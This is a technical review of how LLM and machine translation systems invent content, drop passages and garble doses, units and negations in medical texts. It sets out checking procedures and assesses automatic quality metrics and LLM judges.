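Early work on these errors in neural translation systems, including *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* by Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), separated failures that follow a small disturbance in the source, such as a typo, from failures on clean text. On clean text, a system might repeat a phrase over and over or produce fluent sentences unrelated to the source. *HalOmi*, by Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), provides 5,247 translations by one neural system in 18 translation directions, with hallucinations and omissions marked by hand. Such data had been extremely scarce and mostly limited to a few well-resourced languages.

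HalOmi is now too easy a test for invented content. Wu, Liu and colleagues found that leading LLMs invent almost nothing on it or on similar older test sets. Their result does not cover omissions, which their classification leaves out. Data on invented content has grown much faster than data on omissions. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs, with the hallucinations marked by professional translators.

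Which checks will work depends on how much of the source survives translation. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) found three degrees of survival when LLMs translated pandemic texts from African languages into English.

In the worst cases, the translation keeps none of the original meaning. GPT-5.4 translated a Kanuri sentence about time limits on surveillance powers as a remark that people have ten fingers and ten toes. GPT-4o translated a Nigerian Fulfulde phrase meaning "since you have a fever" as an instruction to prepare a mat for prayer. Many of the inventions had religious themes. The researchers do not explain this, but scripture is among the few long texts available in many small languages, so it probably makes up much of the models' training data in those languages.

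Invented content is harder to spot when it is on topic. One Dinka passage explained that the World Health Organization (WHO) does not recommend coveralls because COVID-19 is a respiratory disease. Gemini translated this as a statement that the WHO had not yet approved the use of masks to prevent the spread of COVID-19. The mistranslation is plausible, and a health worker could act on it.

In the mildest form of invented content, the translation is correct but contains something extra. Gemini translated a Dinka sentence about drive-in COVID tests more or less correctly, then added that everyone tested was remembered in prayer. This also happens with well-resourced languages. Wu, Liu and colleagues give an example in which an English speaker "got" a television box for upstairs, but in the Chinese translation the speaker bought it on Tmall, a shopping site.

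These labels are not standard. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of Sinhala-to-English translation, classes a sentence with one swapped name or altered number as "strongly detached", although most of its content is intact. Hallucination rates from two papers may therefore measure different things.

### How common the errors are now

Bansal and colleagues ran their tests in May and June 2026 on 2,100 sentences in each of 36 languages. The medical conversations whose translations were wholly invented, in Dinka and Kanuri, were sets of 104 sentences. Four evaluators rated samples of Gemini's English against the correct version. They found critical errors of any kind in 38% to 60% of the Dinka sentences, depending on the evaluator, in 7% of the Lingala sentences, and in at most one of 42 Hindi sentences.

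The researchers used small versions of Gemini and Claude and switched off GPT-5.4's step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might do better. Google Translate scored higher than every LLM when translating from both Dinka and Kanuri, but the researchers checked only the LLMs' output for invented content. All of the examples are translations into English, which a clinician would use to read what a patient has written. The automatic scores were even lower for translations from English.

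When asked to translate into Dinka, Claude declined 45% of the sentences, usually explaining that it lacked reliable knowledge of the language, and Gemini returned nothing for 55%. Gemini also returned nothing for 79% of the sentences it was asked to translate into Kanuri. GPT-5.4 translated every sentence into Dinka, but its text scored about 3 out of 100 for overlap with a human translation, and a score below 10 means a translation is almost useless. A refusal is better than a useless translation if a person sees it, but if an automated system pastes the output straight into a leaflet, a blank reply becomes an omission.

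For widely used languages, the best-known recent figures come from HalloMTBench, a test set by Wu, Liu and colleagues. For 16 of the 17 LLMs that translated it, between 33% and 58% of the output counted as hallucinated. The other, a small model, reached 84%. These numbers can't be read as everyday rates because of how the researchers chose the sentences.

Four LLMs translated the four million texts, producing about 16 million translations. Three LLM judges then checked these for invented content, repetition, untranslated text and output in the wrong language. When at least two judges agreed on a problem, a team of five linguists confirmed and classified it. This left 5,435 translations, whose source texts make up the benchmark. At least one strong model had therefore already failed on each text in the benchmark.

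The same data imply an everyday rate of 5,435 in 16 million, or about one translation in 3,000. This is a minimum, since the linguists saw only what the judges had flagged. It also includes errors that any reader of the target language would notice at once. For GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, about two-thirds of the failures were in the wrong language, such as Chinese instead of Japanese. For Qwen3-Max, 69% of the failures were invented additions.

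Omissions are harder to count, and the figures are rougher. In *M2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had the LLM Gemini 2.0 Flash estimate how much of the source's meaning survived in translations between English and Chinese, German or Japanese. GPT-4o preserved 97.9%, and the weakest of the open models 95.1%. Gemini makes errors and was also one of the systems compared, so a loss of about 2% is only a rough estimate. The researchers also found that partly incomplete translations often get general quality scores that are too high.

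The clearest recent evidence on omissions comes from translations of Buddhist scriptures in Pali, an ancient Indian language. In *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) had four LLMs (Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) translate 1,700 passages, averaging 42 words, for which three published English translations exist. Software measured how much each of the 6,800 outputs differed from the human versions. Three LLM judges then reviewed the 1,203 that differed most and labelled 169 as major errors, meaning they would materially mislead a reader.

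Omission was the most common major error, with 52 cases, compared with 20 for added content. Grok 4.3 produced 48 of the 52, a rate of nearly 3% of its passages, while the other three models produced four in total across 5,100 translations. The usual advice to watch for omissions is therefore much more urgent for some models than for others, and a hospital can find out how much it matters only by testing the model it uses.

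These counts are too low. The judges caught 10 of 15 major errors in a sample that one of the researchers had labelled. The sample also included 200 translations that were not judged because they were close to the human versions, and three major errors were found among them. At that rate, the unjudged translations would contain about 80 more. Each request to Grok contained about 15 passages, and nobody has tested whether it would have omitted less text if it had translated them one at a time.

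### A checking procedure

The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Someone who reads only the source language can do the first four, which matters in a clinic where nobody on duty reads the target language. The times are rough estimates for a one- or two-page sheet.

| Step | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Split the source and the translation into numbered sentences and list items | A few minutes, or almost nothing if the prompt asks for numbered output | Anything lost or added inside a segment |
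| Look for blank, refused or cut-off passages | A minute | Passages that the model invented instead of refusing |
| Count sentences and list items | A minute or two | An omission that an extra or divided sentence cancels out |
| Compare lengths, segment by segment | Seconds with a spreadsheet | Short omissions, and inventions of about the right length |
| Align the words or phrases within each pair of segments | Software and someone to run it, or a bilingual reader's time | Wrong words that are related in meaning |
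| Read whatever has no match | A reader of both languages, for a few passages | Anything that an earlier step matched wrongly |

The segments should be small. Metzger and colleagues gave every passage an identifier and had the models return it with the translation. All four models returned all 1,700 passages, so the identifiers did not reveal Grok's omissions, which were inside the passages. Numbering each sentence would have exposed any that were missing entirely. The model can still translate a paragraph at a time, with the sentence numbers included, so that it keeps the context.

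Refusals in English stand out on a Somali page, but blank replies are easy to miss once software joins the translated segments, so the program should stop if any segment comes back empty. Content filters cause some of the gaps. OpenAI's filter blocked 27% of the sentences when GPT-5.4 translated ordinary pandemic material from Lingala into English. The end of the document needs a separate check because models sometimes stop early and many services cap output length. Most model interfaces report whether a reply ended at the cap. Bansal and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4-mini, with its reasoning left on, could use so many tokens that it produced no translation.

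Counting works best on lists. If the source gives five reasons to return to the emergency department and the translation gives four, the missing one may be the one that applies to the patient. A mismatch does not prove there is an error, since a translator may reasonably merge two short sentences or split a long one. There can also be errors when the counts match.

Comparing lengths is useful only segment by segment. Suppose an English sheet of 300 words normally becomes 345 words in Spanish. If the translation drops a 12-word warning, it will have about 331 words, and nobody would notice that it is 4% shorter than expected. In a segment-by-segment comparison, however, the translation of that warning has a length of zero. Averages can also mislead. In the Pali audit, Grok's translations were on average 6% longer than the human ones, although Grok left out the most of any model. Even among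 the translations that went to the judges, length was only weakly related to major errors (a correlation of −0.12).

A partial omission is harder to detect. "Take one tablet a day with food" has seven words, and so does a complete Spanish version, "Tome una tableta al día con alimentos". Without "con alimentos", the Spanish has five. That ratio of 5 to 7 may signal an omission, but some correct translations are just as short, so a checker who flags every ratio that low to catch this error will also spend time on good sentences. A missing "not" hardly changes the length and needs a separate check.

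Word alignment looks inside the segment. The software represents every word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then compares each source word $i$ with each word $j$ of the translation to get a similarity $S_{ij}$. A source word's unmatched score is

$$d_i = 1 - \max_j S_{ij}$$

so a word with no close counterpart scores high and may be missing from the translation. Running the calculation from the translation to the source finds additions. Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026), in *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, tested this method on translations in which professionals had marked omissions and additions. From English to German, one segment at a time, their best version gave a truly omitted word a higher score than an ordinary word 87% of the time. From Japanese to Chinese the figure was 80%.

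That result is less impressive than it sounds because ordinary words vastly outnumber missing ones. In a 300-word sheet with a three-word omission, 13% of the ordinary words, or nearly 40, would rank above a typical missing word. A bilingual reader can use the scores to decide where to look first, but a passage with a low score may still contain errors.

Splitting the text before aligning it also helps. In a whole leaflet, the software can match an omitted "tablet" to the same word in another sentence. For English to German omissions, the plain method's score fell from 86% on segments to 83% on whole documents. Wastl and colleagues recovered the loss by having the software match large blocks of text first and then smaller ones within them. Asking an LLM to align the text in one go worked much worse. GPT-5.4-mini aligned single sentences tolerably in some languages, but on whole documents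 almost none of its links were right.

A second LLM needs careful instructions to find what is missing from a translation. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave models draft answer keys for a vocabulary task, some with wrong answers added and some with right answers removed. Two smaller Qwen2.5 models caught 71% and 86% of the additions but only 10% and 15% of the omissions. The largest caught 38% of the omissions, mainly by suggesting a great many answers that did not belong. These are old models, and checking a translation is easier than this task because the complete source is available for comparison. Still, a missing item, unlike an added one, isn't visible in the text being checked. Asking the model for the counterpart of each numbered source sentence in turn is therefore likely to work better than asking whether the translation is complete.

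Finally, a person who reads both languages checks the unmatched text. For each unmatched source sentence, they decide whether the content is missing or has moved into a neighbouring sentence. For each unmatched part of the translation, they decide whether the source supports it. A second translation by a different model can help, because models seldom fail in the same place. In the Pali audit, 150 passages had at least one major error, and in 132 of those only one model had made one, although the judges did not look at every model's version of each passage. If a sentence appears in one translation but not the other, the reader can check it against the source. If content is missing, correcting that sentence is safer than retranslating the whole document, because a new translation can drop something else.

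The procedure fails on languages like Dinka. The remark about fingers and toes is one complete sentence, in good English, where one sentence should be, so it would pass every step before alignment. For languages that a model handles this badly, someone who reads both languages has to compare every sentence with the source, and it is usually quicker to have that person translate the text.

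## Checking doses, numbers and negations

A translation can translate every sentence of the source and still give the wrong dose. A misplaced decimal point, "mg" in place of "mcg", or a dropped "not" barely changes a sentence's length and leaves its grammar intact, so checks for missing or invented content usually don't detect these errors. Finding them requires comparing the drug, amount, frequency and other details of each instruction with the source, one by one.

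### Why the shortest words carry the most risk

Readers can usually work out a mistranslated word from the words around it. If a sheet about a sprain calls the ankle by an odd name, the patient will still know which joint to rest. Context is less useful for catching a wrong number, because "Take 2 tablets" and "Take 4 tablets" are equally sensible, and often nothing else on the sheet shows which is right. Negations have the same problem, since a pharmacist might say either "take it with milk" or "do not take it with milk".

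Context makes most of a translation model's word choices easy, but several numbers are plausible after "take", and the model can only tell which is right from the source. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *As Easy as 1, 2, 3* that translation software often splits a long number into fragments of uneven size, which the model then has to put together correctly. They also note that a wrong number barely lowers the usual automatic scores, because it is typically one wrong token in an otherwise good sentence.

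### Numbers, units and frequency

The best-known dose errors come from pharmacy labels in the Bronx, New York. Sharif and Tse (2010), in *Accuracy of computer-generated, Spanish-language medicine labels*, found errors in half of the Spanish labels they examined. According to Fox News' *Drug label accuracy getting lost in translation*, the researchers surveyed 286 pharmacies. About three-quarters offered Spanish labels, and nearly 90% of those used a computer program to translate them. The researchers produced 76 labels with 13 of the 14 programs that pharmacists had named. Thirty-two labels were incomplete, and six had major spelling or grammar errors. The error rate among labels that patients took home would depend on how many pharmacies used each program, so it could differ from 50%.

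The most dangerous error came from the word "once", which means eleven in Spanish. A Spanish speaker could read a label that kept the English "once a day" as eleven times a day. ABC7 Chicago's *Computer-translated Rx labels often have errors* (2010) describes a man who should have taken two blood pressure medicines once a day and took 11 instead. Pharmacy Times reported other labels that read "two kiss" and "by the little", probably because *dos veces* (two times) was misspelled as *dos besos* and *por la boca* (by mouth) as *por la poca*.

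These programs predate neural translation. One chain's program could not translate "dropperful" or "for thirty days", according to a commentary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. Current LLMs handle such phrases easily, so the 50% figure is weak evidence of how they perform.

Wang and colleagues tested how well neural systems translate numbers between English and German, Chinese, Tamil and Nepali, in both directions. They filled template sentences with random numbers in 25 formats, ran them through two commercial systems and a set of research models, and counted a pass only if the number came out exactly right. Numbers written as words were the hardest, with an average pass rate of 71%. In one case "two hundred and two kg" became 220 kg in Chinese. From English into Nepali, which has its own digits, one commercial system got only 18% of plain whole numbers right, and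 it turned 670 cases of COVID-19 into 70,700. But the systems were nearly perfect from English into Tamil, which, like Nepali, has little training text, so the amount of training text for a language does not reliably predict how well a system will handle its numbers.

German swaps the comma and full stop in numbers, so the English 1,500.5 becomes 1.500,5. The commercial systems failed 17% and 20% of the English-to-German tests of these separators, often by leaving them unchanged. Each system turned a distance of 9,756.001 miles into 9.756.001, which a German reader would take as nearly ten million. An unchanged "1,500 mg" on a German medicine sheet means one and a half milligrams. In Spanish, the correct form depends on the patient's country, because Spain uses a decimal comma and Mexico a decimal point. Few prescriptions contain a number like 9,756.001, though, so the failure rates for medicine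 sheets are probably lower than in these tests.

The closest equivalent for LLMs is *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). They tested nine open models on translating sentences from real business documents between Chinese and English, and listed every acceptable form of each number. The models did worst on large units such as "million", which they have to convert because Chinese counts in units of ten thousand and a hundred million. On average, they got 18% of these wrong from English into Chinese. They got only about 1% of decimals wrong, and decimals matter more for doses. However, they got 9% of ranges such as "between 300 and 500" wrong and 8% of fractions, which is worrying because dosing instructions use both, as in "every 4 to 6 hours" and "half a tablet". The figure for fractions is rough because there were only 45 in that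 direction. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and two of them got every fraction right.

In one of the errors they report, a model turned "five out of six unsafe signals" into "six out of five". This is hard to catch by looking at digits because both numbers are still there, but in swapped positions.

A translation can also keep the right number but get the unit wrong. *Bridging Language Barriers in Healthcare* (2025), a study of Arabic LLMs, compares translations of an exam question about which cannula (a thin tube placed in a vein) to use for a rapid blood transfusion. The answer options were 18, 20, 22 and 24 gauge. All three systems shown kept the numbers, but one rendered "gauge" as "qij." and another as "Gg.", "Gs." and "Gig." in the same list. A real but incorrect unit is more dangerous than obvious nonsense like "qij.", because readers are less likely to notice it. For example,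 machine translation turned 200 acres into 200 hectares in a Danish law question that Thellmann and colleagues examined. In medicine, confusing micrograms with milligrams is especially serious because they differ by a factor of a thousand. Levothyroxine, a common thyroid medicine, comes in doses of around 100 micrograms, and "100 mg" would look ordinary to a patient.

Frequency errors don't always involve a number. UC Davis Health's *MIS Newsletter May 2021* (2021) records a second error in the Armenian sentence that translated ibuprofen as an anti-tank missile. The English said to take ibuprofen "as needed for pain", but the Armenian, translated back into English, said "as much as you need for pain". "As needed" refers to when to take a dose, while "as much as you need" removes the limit on its size, so the sentence would have been more dangerous if the drug name had been right.

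### Drug names and abbreviations

Drug names are the easiest item to check if the translation keeps them in English, as the hospital translators in the study by Wu and colleagues preferred. Anyone can then search the translation for the name, even without knowing the language. This search would have caught the drug name translated as "missile" and the Coumadin translated as "soybean". If the language uses another script, the English name can go in brackets after the local one. The source text should also use the name on the patient's bottle, since someone told to stop Coumadin may have a bottle that says warfarin.

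Abbreviations are best written out before translation. In Wu's study, every potentially harmful rating for Copilot and Google Translate was for abbreviations or for the explanation of the diagnosis or results. None was for medicine directions, but the study used only four short sheets, so this is only mild reassurance. Prescribers' shorthand is riskier than "PCP" or "CT" because it often gives the dose schedule. "BID" means twice a day, "PRN" means as needed, and "QD" (every day) is one letter away from "QOD" (every other day). Writing these out in the source takes seconds and gives a checker ordinary words to compare.

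### Lost and misplaced negations

*It's not a Non-Issue* (Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) compared human ratings of translated sentences with and without a negation, using systems entered in the 2018 and 2019 rounds of a large annual machine translation competition. The comparison covered 17 translation directions. For the best system in each direction, negated sentences were rated lower in Turkish, Russian, Estonian, Lithuanian and Gujarati but somewhat higher in Finnish and Kazakh. The largest percentage drop was 69%, for Turkish into English, but the average rating there was already close to zero, so the actual drop was about 0.03 standard deviations. The ratings cover whole sentences, so they cannot show whether the negation itself was wrong.

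Their examples are more useful than the averages, because they separate the ways a negation can fail:

- In one Turkish sentence the system dropped the negation. The advice not to run for public office if you can't take heat from voters became a statement that if you can't take criticism, you're a candidate.
- A Lithuanian sentence came out reversed. A lawyer who wanted a "not guilty" verdict overturned became one who wanted a conviction lifted.
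- The negation in a Finnish sentence ended up on the wrong words. "The reason is not the Last Judgment" became "The last judgment is not the reason."
- A German sentence kept its "no" and lost what it applied to, so that "no exchange of personal data" became "no exchange of personnel".

Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, trained their own neural systems and checked by hand how they translated negations between English and German and between English and Chinese, using Sherlock Holmes stories for the Chinese. The systems translated 95.7% of negations correctly from English into German, 94.8% from German into English, 93.4% from English into Chinese and 91.7% from Chinese into English. Dropping the negation was the main error in three of the four directions. Placing it on the wrong words accounted for less than 1% of cases.

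The researchers also tested whether the English-to-Chinese system leaned towards dropping negations or adding them. They gave it a correct translation beside a copy with the negation removed, and recorded which one it scored as more probable. It preferred the wrong copy 8% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the wrong copy had an extra negation instead. Dropping a negation is the worse error in a medicine sheet, because it turns a warning into an instruction. The researchers suspect that the training data causes this bias. Human translators often rephrase sentences to avoid "not", and about 17% of the Chinese–English examples had a negation on one side only.

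### Tests of current models

Few studies have tested models from 2025 and 2026 on any of this. The most recent, *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, mainly examines how models represent negation internally and reports accuracy as a by-product. It covers six small open models. Translating from English into Vietnamese, each model kept the negation in 96 to 100 of 100 short test sentences. The models also did well on 216 longer sentences, though slightly worse than on the positive versions. These results are clearly better than those of the 2021 systems.

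However, the researchers deliberately used clean sentences, and the English ones are statements such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight." They excluded *đừng* and *bié*, common ways to begin a "don't" command in Vietnamese and Chinese, from the short sentences. They also excluded longer sentences where it was unclear what the "not" applied to. Discharge sheets contain many commands, so the good results may not carry over to them. Larger models also make negation errors. In the Pali audit by Metzger and colleagues, 13 of Grok 4.3's major errors were reversed or faulty negations.

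The evidence on medicine directions is even more limited. Wu and colleagues used tools from 2024. *Comprehension of medication-related information translated from Japanese to Southeast Asian Languages* tested whether people in Japan understood medicine information that Google Translate had translated into their languages. The researchers concluded that relying on Google Translate alone is dangerous. Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested newer LLMs but did not count wrong doses separately. Nobody seems to have published a test in which reviewers check each dose, unit and frequency in a current model's translations. The best models probably make few such errors in Spanish or Chinese, but the rate is unknown.

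### Comparing the texts field by field

Wang and colleagues suggest comparing all the numbers in a translation with those in the source, which software can do. This is a good start, but it misses errors like "six out of five". A stricter check records what each number refers to. Researchers who extract prescriptions from medical notes have long used drug name, dosage, frequency and route as standard fields, according to *Automatic Posology Structuration* (2025), a study of French prescriptions. For checking translations, it makes sense to split dosage into amount and unit, and to add duration and prohibitions.

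Suppose the English sheet has this line: "Take one 100 mg capsule of doxycycline by mouth twice a day for 7 days. Do not take antacids within 2 hours of a dose." A faulty Spanish translation might read: "Tome una cápsula de 100 mg de doxycycline por vía oral cada dos días durante 7 días. No tome antiácidos en las 2 horas antes o después de cada dosis."

| Field | English | Spanish | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
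| Drug | doxycycline | doxycycline | Yes |
| Amount | one capsule, 100 | una cápsula, 100 | Yes |
| Unit | mg | mg | Yes |
| Route | by mouth | por vía oral (by mouth) | Yes |
| Frequency | twice a day | cada dos días (every two days) | **No** |
| Duration | 7 days | 7 días | Yes |
| Prohibition | no antacids within 2 hours | no antacids in the 2 hours before or after | Yes |

A check of the numbers alone would pass this translation. With the number words converted into digits, both texts contain 1, 100, 2, 7 and 2, in the same order. The error appears only when the checker works out how many doses the patient would take. For $f$ doses a day over $d$ days, or one dose every $k$ days, the number of doses is

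$$N = f \times d \qquad \text{or} \qquad N = \lceil d / k \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up, because the first dose falls on day one. The English gives 2 × 7 = 14 doses. The Spanish gives 7 ÷ 2, rounded up to 4, on days one, three, five and seven. The patient would take 400 mg of an antibiotic instead of 1,400 mg. The bottle offers another check, since a pharmacy that dispensed 14 capsules expected the patient to take 14.

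The calculation also prevents some false alarms. If the Spanish had said *cada 12 horas* (every 12 hours), the digits would differ from the English, but 24 ÷ 12 gives the same two doses a day.

A clinician who reads no Spanish can check the drug, the digits and the "mg" in under a minute. Checking the other fields takes software or someone who reads the language. One option is to have a second LLM list the fields from the translation without seeing the English, since it might otherwise fill in what it expects to find. Tang, Yu and colleagues did something similar for large numbers. An LLM extracted the number pairs from the source and translation, and a short program converted them to digits and replaced any number that did not match. This worked better than giving the model conversion rules or asking it to translate step by step. On a medicine sheet, the program should flag mismatches for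 a person to correct, since an extraction mistake would put a wrong number into a correct translation.

Extraction software makes mistakes. *Use of text-mining methods to improve efficiency* describes a program that used hand-written rules to turn dose instructions into structured data. Of the 15,593 instructions that reviewers checked, the program produced a result for 84%, and about 6% of those results were wrong. If software with the same error rate read both the source and the translation, and its mistakes were independent, about 11% of the lines it could read in both texts would contain an extraction error, even if every translation were perfect. LLMs may do better. The reviewers also objected to reading "every 4 hours" as six times a day, because patients take fewer doses than that. A translation check is therefore safer if it keeps "every 4 hours" as an interval and compares it with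 the interval in the other text.

Asking an LLM directly whether a translation contains a critical error is quicker. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) does this for English into German, with prompts that list wrong numbers, dates and units, reversed negations and health risks among the errors to flag. One prompt instructs the model to report no error when it is uncertain. That may suit a general test, but a hospital should reverse the instruction. A false alarm takes someone a minute to check, while a missed dose error could harm a patient.

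Another approach is to build the translated line from separate fields. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an Amazon Pharmacy system that uses a language model to extract the core parts of a prescription, such as dosage and frequency, and then assembles them into complete directions. The same method could work across languages. A qualified translator would approve the translations of phrases such as "twice a day" and "by mouth" once, and software would fill in the numbers. As the Bronx labels show, fixed phrases may not cover every direction. When the program has no approved translation for a word such as "dropperful", it must stop and alert a person instead of printing the English word.

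### Errors that need a reader

The last column of this table gives the most that a field-by-field rule can do.

| Error | Example | Does a rule catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed digits | 202 kg becomes 220 kg | Yes, if it converts number words into digits |
| Unchanged separator | "1,500 mg" on a German sheet | Only if it reads each number by the conventions of its own language |
| Wrong or garbled unit | "gauge" becomes "qij." | Yes, if it rejects any unit not on its list |
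| Untranslated word | "once a day" on a Spanish label | Yes, as 1 against 11 |
| Lost "not" | "Don't run" becomes "you're a candidate" | Usually, by counting negations |
| Misplaced "not" | "The last judgment is not the reason" | No |
| Reversed condition | "unless" becomes "if" | No |
| Ambiguous source | "Hold the kidney medicine" | No |

Counting negations in both texts would catch the Turkish and Lithuanian examples, where a "not" disappeared, but miss the Finnish and German ones, where the count stayed the same. It also raises many false alarms, since "avoid alcohol" is a correct translation of "do not drink alcohol". In the 2021 hand count from Chinese into English, about 12% of negations were correctly rephrased without a negative word and about 8% were mistranslated, so most of the sentences that a counting rule flagged there would have been fine. Someone still has to read each flagged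 sentence, but that is much less work than reading the whole sheet.

Misplaced negation can come from a difference between languages. Hossain and colleagues note that "not X and Y" in English can mean either "neither" or "not both", whereas in Hungarian, Russian and Italian it can only mean "neither". For example, an English-speaking patient on warfarin will probably read "Do not take ibuprofen and warfarin" as a warning against combining them. A word-for-word Russian translation means "take neither", and a patient who follows it will stop taking a blood thinner. Every field in the two versions matches, and the translator has arguably made no mistake. "Do not take ibuprofen while you are taking warfarin" is safe in all of these languages.

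None of these studies tested conditions such as "unless" and "only if" separately, so there is no error rate for them. The simplest way to check one is to list the possible situations and ask what the patient should do in each. With "Do not take a second tablet unless the pain returns", the patient may take the tablet if the pain returns and should not if it does not. A bilingual reader who has not seen the English then uses the translation to answer what the patient should do in each situation. A translation that means "Take a second tablet only if the pain returns" gives the same answers, so it is correct even without the "not". One that means "Do not take a second tablet if the pain returns" gives the opposite answer for the first situation. A sentence with two conditions has four situations to check, and it is usually easier to split it into two sentences before translating.

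## Scoring translations automatically

Checking every dose and every "not" takes time, and a hospital that translates thousands of sheets a year would like software to do part of the work. Several kinds of program can score a translation in seconds. The scores help people choose between translation systems and decide which sentences a translator should read first. But a good score is weak evidence that a particular sheet is safe, because a harmful error may barely change it.

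### How the scores work

BLEU, which dates from 2002, is the oldest score still in wide use. It needs a reference translation and measures how many runs of one, two, three and four words the two versions share. If $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word runs that also occur in the reference, $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

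The first factor penalises an output that is shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference, in English for simplicity, is "Take this medicine with food twice a day" and the output is "Do not take this medicine with food twice a day". The shares are 8/10, 7/9, 6/8 and 5/7, which gives a BLEU score of 0.76 out of 1. A correct version, "Have this medication at mealtimes two times daily", has only the word "this" in common with the reference and scores 0. *Benchmarking AI-Powered Translation of the EQ-5D-5L Patient-Reported Outcome Measure Using Automated Metrics*, a study of a translated health questionnaire, describes scores above 0.5 as generally a sign of high quality, a threshold the reversed instruction easily exceeds.

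A related score, chrF, counts shared characters instead of words, which suits languages with many word endings. It has the same trouble with synonyms, as *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools* notes. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) reports that BLEU's correlation with human judgments had mostly disappeared once translation quality improved.

COMET is a scoring model trained on human ratings from WMT, the annual machine translation competition. A multilingual language model converts the source, the output and the reference into lists of numbers, and a further layer uses these to predict the rating a human would give. COMET can give a good paraphrase a high score, but its scores come with no explanation.

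Sentence-embedding similarity uses no human ratings. LaBSE, a Google model that covers more than 100 languages, turns a sentence into a list of numbers (a vector) so that sentences with the same meaning get similar vectors in any of those languages. The score for a source vector $u$ and a translation vector $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

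*"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* scored English translations of French medical texts this way. It used three other embedding models, which different teams had trained independently, to reduce the risk that all three shared a bias.

A score that depends on a human reference translation cannot grade a new discharge sheet, because a hospital that had a human translation would use it instead. New text can be scored with embedding similarity, quality estimation or an LLM judge. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), which describes Google's entries in a WMT contest, divides trained metrics into those that predict a single number and those that mark the faulty words and rate how serious each error is. The second kind is more useful to a translator, who can go straight to the marked words.

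An LLM judge needs no special training. It reads the source and the translation and returns a score or, in the approach that *The Devil is in the Errors* developed, a list of errors with a category and severity for each. A program then adds up the errors by the MQM scheme that human graders use. In the standard formula, a major error counts for 5 points, a minor one for 1 and a punctuation error for 0.1. Five slightly awkward phrases therefore count as much as one reversed instruction, so a hospital should look at the list as well as the total.

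### Tests with inserted errors

To test whether a score responds to an error, one can put the error into a good translation and score both versions. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, did this for COMET on translations between German and English. They had first used COMET to choose the best of 100 candidate translations of each sentence, and noticed that the chosen translations often contained wrong numbers. For a sentence about a musician who left a band in 1970, the chosen translation gave the year as 1980. About 7% of the numbers were wrong in translations chosen with COMET, compared with 4.4% in those chosen with BLEU. With a newer version of COMET, nearly 17% were wrong.

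They then made single small changes to correct translations. Replacing one digit lowered the COMET score by an average of 0.024 from German into English and 0.011 from English into German. Replacing one letter in an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.270 and 0.180 respectively, more than ten times as much. The scores of two correct human translations of the same text differed by 0.111 on average, so the effect of a wrong digit is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Changes to people's names also had too little effect, though the shortfall was smaller than for digits.

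Scoring against human translations instead of the 100 candidates made COMET more sensitive overall, but changing a noun still affected the score far more than changing a number. The researchers also retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples in which they had corrupted a number or name and lowered the rating. This helped, but replacing a digit still affected the score much less than replacing a letter. BLEU did better here because it counts exact matches, and a wrong number doesn't match.

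These results cover one family of scores in two directions, and the versions tested are now several years old. The ACES challenge sets, also from 2022, extended the method to 68 kinds of error in 146 language pairs and showed that many scores relied on overlap with the reference and made little use of the source. Around the same time, WMT's critical error detection task took a more practical approach, testing whether programs could detect translations containing an error with serious consequences, such as a changed number, a reversed meaning or a new health risk. The LLM prompts that list critical errors, mentioned above in connection with doses, continue that work.

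Quality estimation can also be unreliable when a translation omits part of the source. In their *M2PO* study, Wang and colleagues ran two widely used programs, xCOMET and COMETKiwi, on the hand-marked translations in HalOmi. Both gave sensible scores when nearly all or almost none of the source's meaning had survived. When an LLM estimated that 30% to 80% of the meaning remained, the scores no longer rose reliably with completeness, and fluent but incomplete translations often scored well. The average log-probability that a translation model assigned to the text rose steadily with completeness. Where a translation service returns those probabilities, they may be worth recording alongside the quality score.

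### LLM judges in 2025 and 2026

Two studies from October 2026 give quite different impressions of LLM judges. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four LLMs with professional annotators on English–German and Chinese–English translations. It measured agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right. On omissions, human annotators scored only 0.36 against one another. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.30 against the human annotators, and the three open models scored 0.06 to 0.15. The results for additions were similar. All four LLMs scored zero on text that the translation system had left untranslated, an error that much simpler software can find.

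The low human figure affects how to interpret the others, because if two professionals seldom mark the same omission, a judge that disagrees with one of them is not necessarily wrong. The LLMs were also not the strongest available, and the researchers switched off reasoning in two of them.

Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, used newer models and spent more effort on the instructions. Professional linguists marked errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations chosen for their difficulty. For each reader or program, the table gives the share of the severe errors marked by an expert that it also marked, and the share of its own severe flags that matched an expert's.

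| Who or what marked the errors | Severe errors found | Severe flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert linguist | 65% | 65% |
| Russian speaker with good English, no translation training | 56% | 63% |
| xCOMET, a trained quality estimation program | 34% | 37% |
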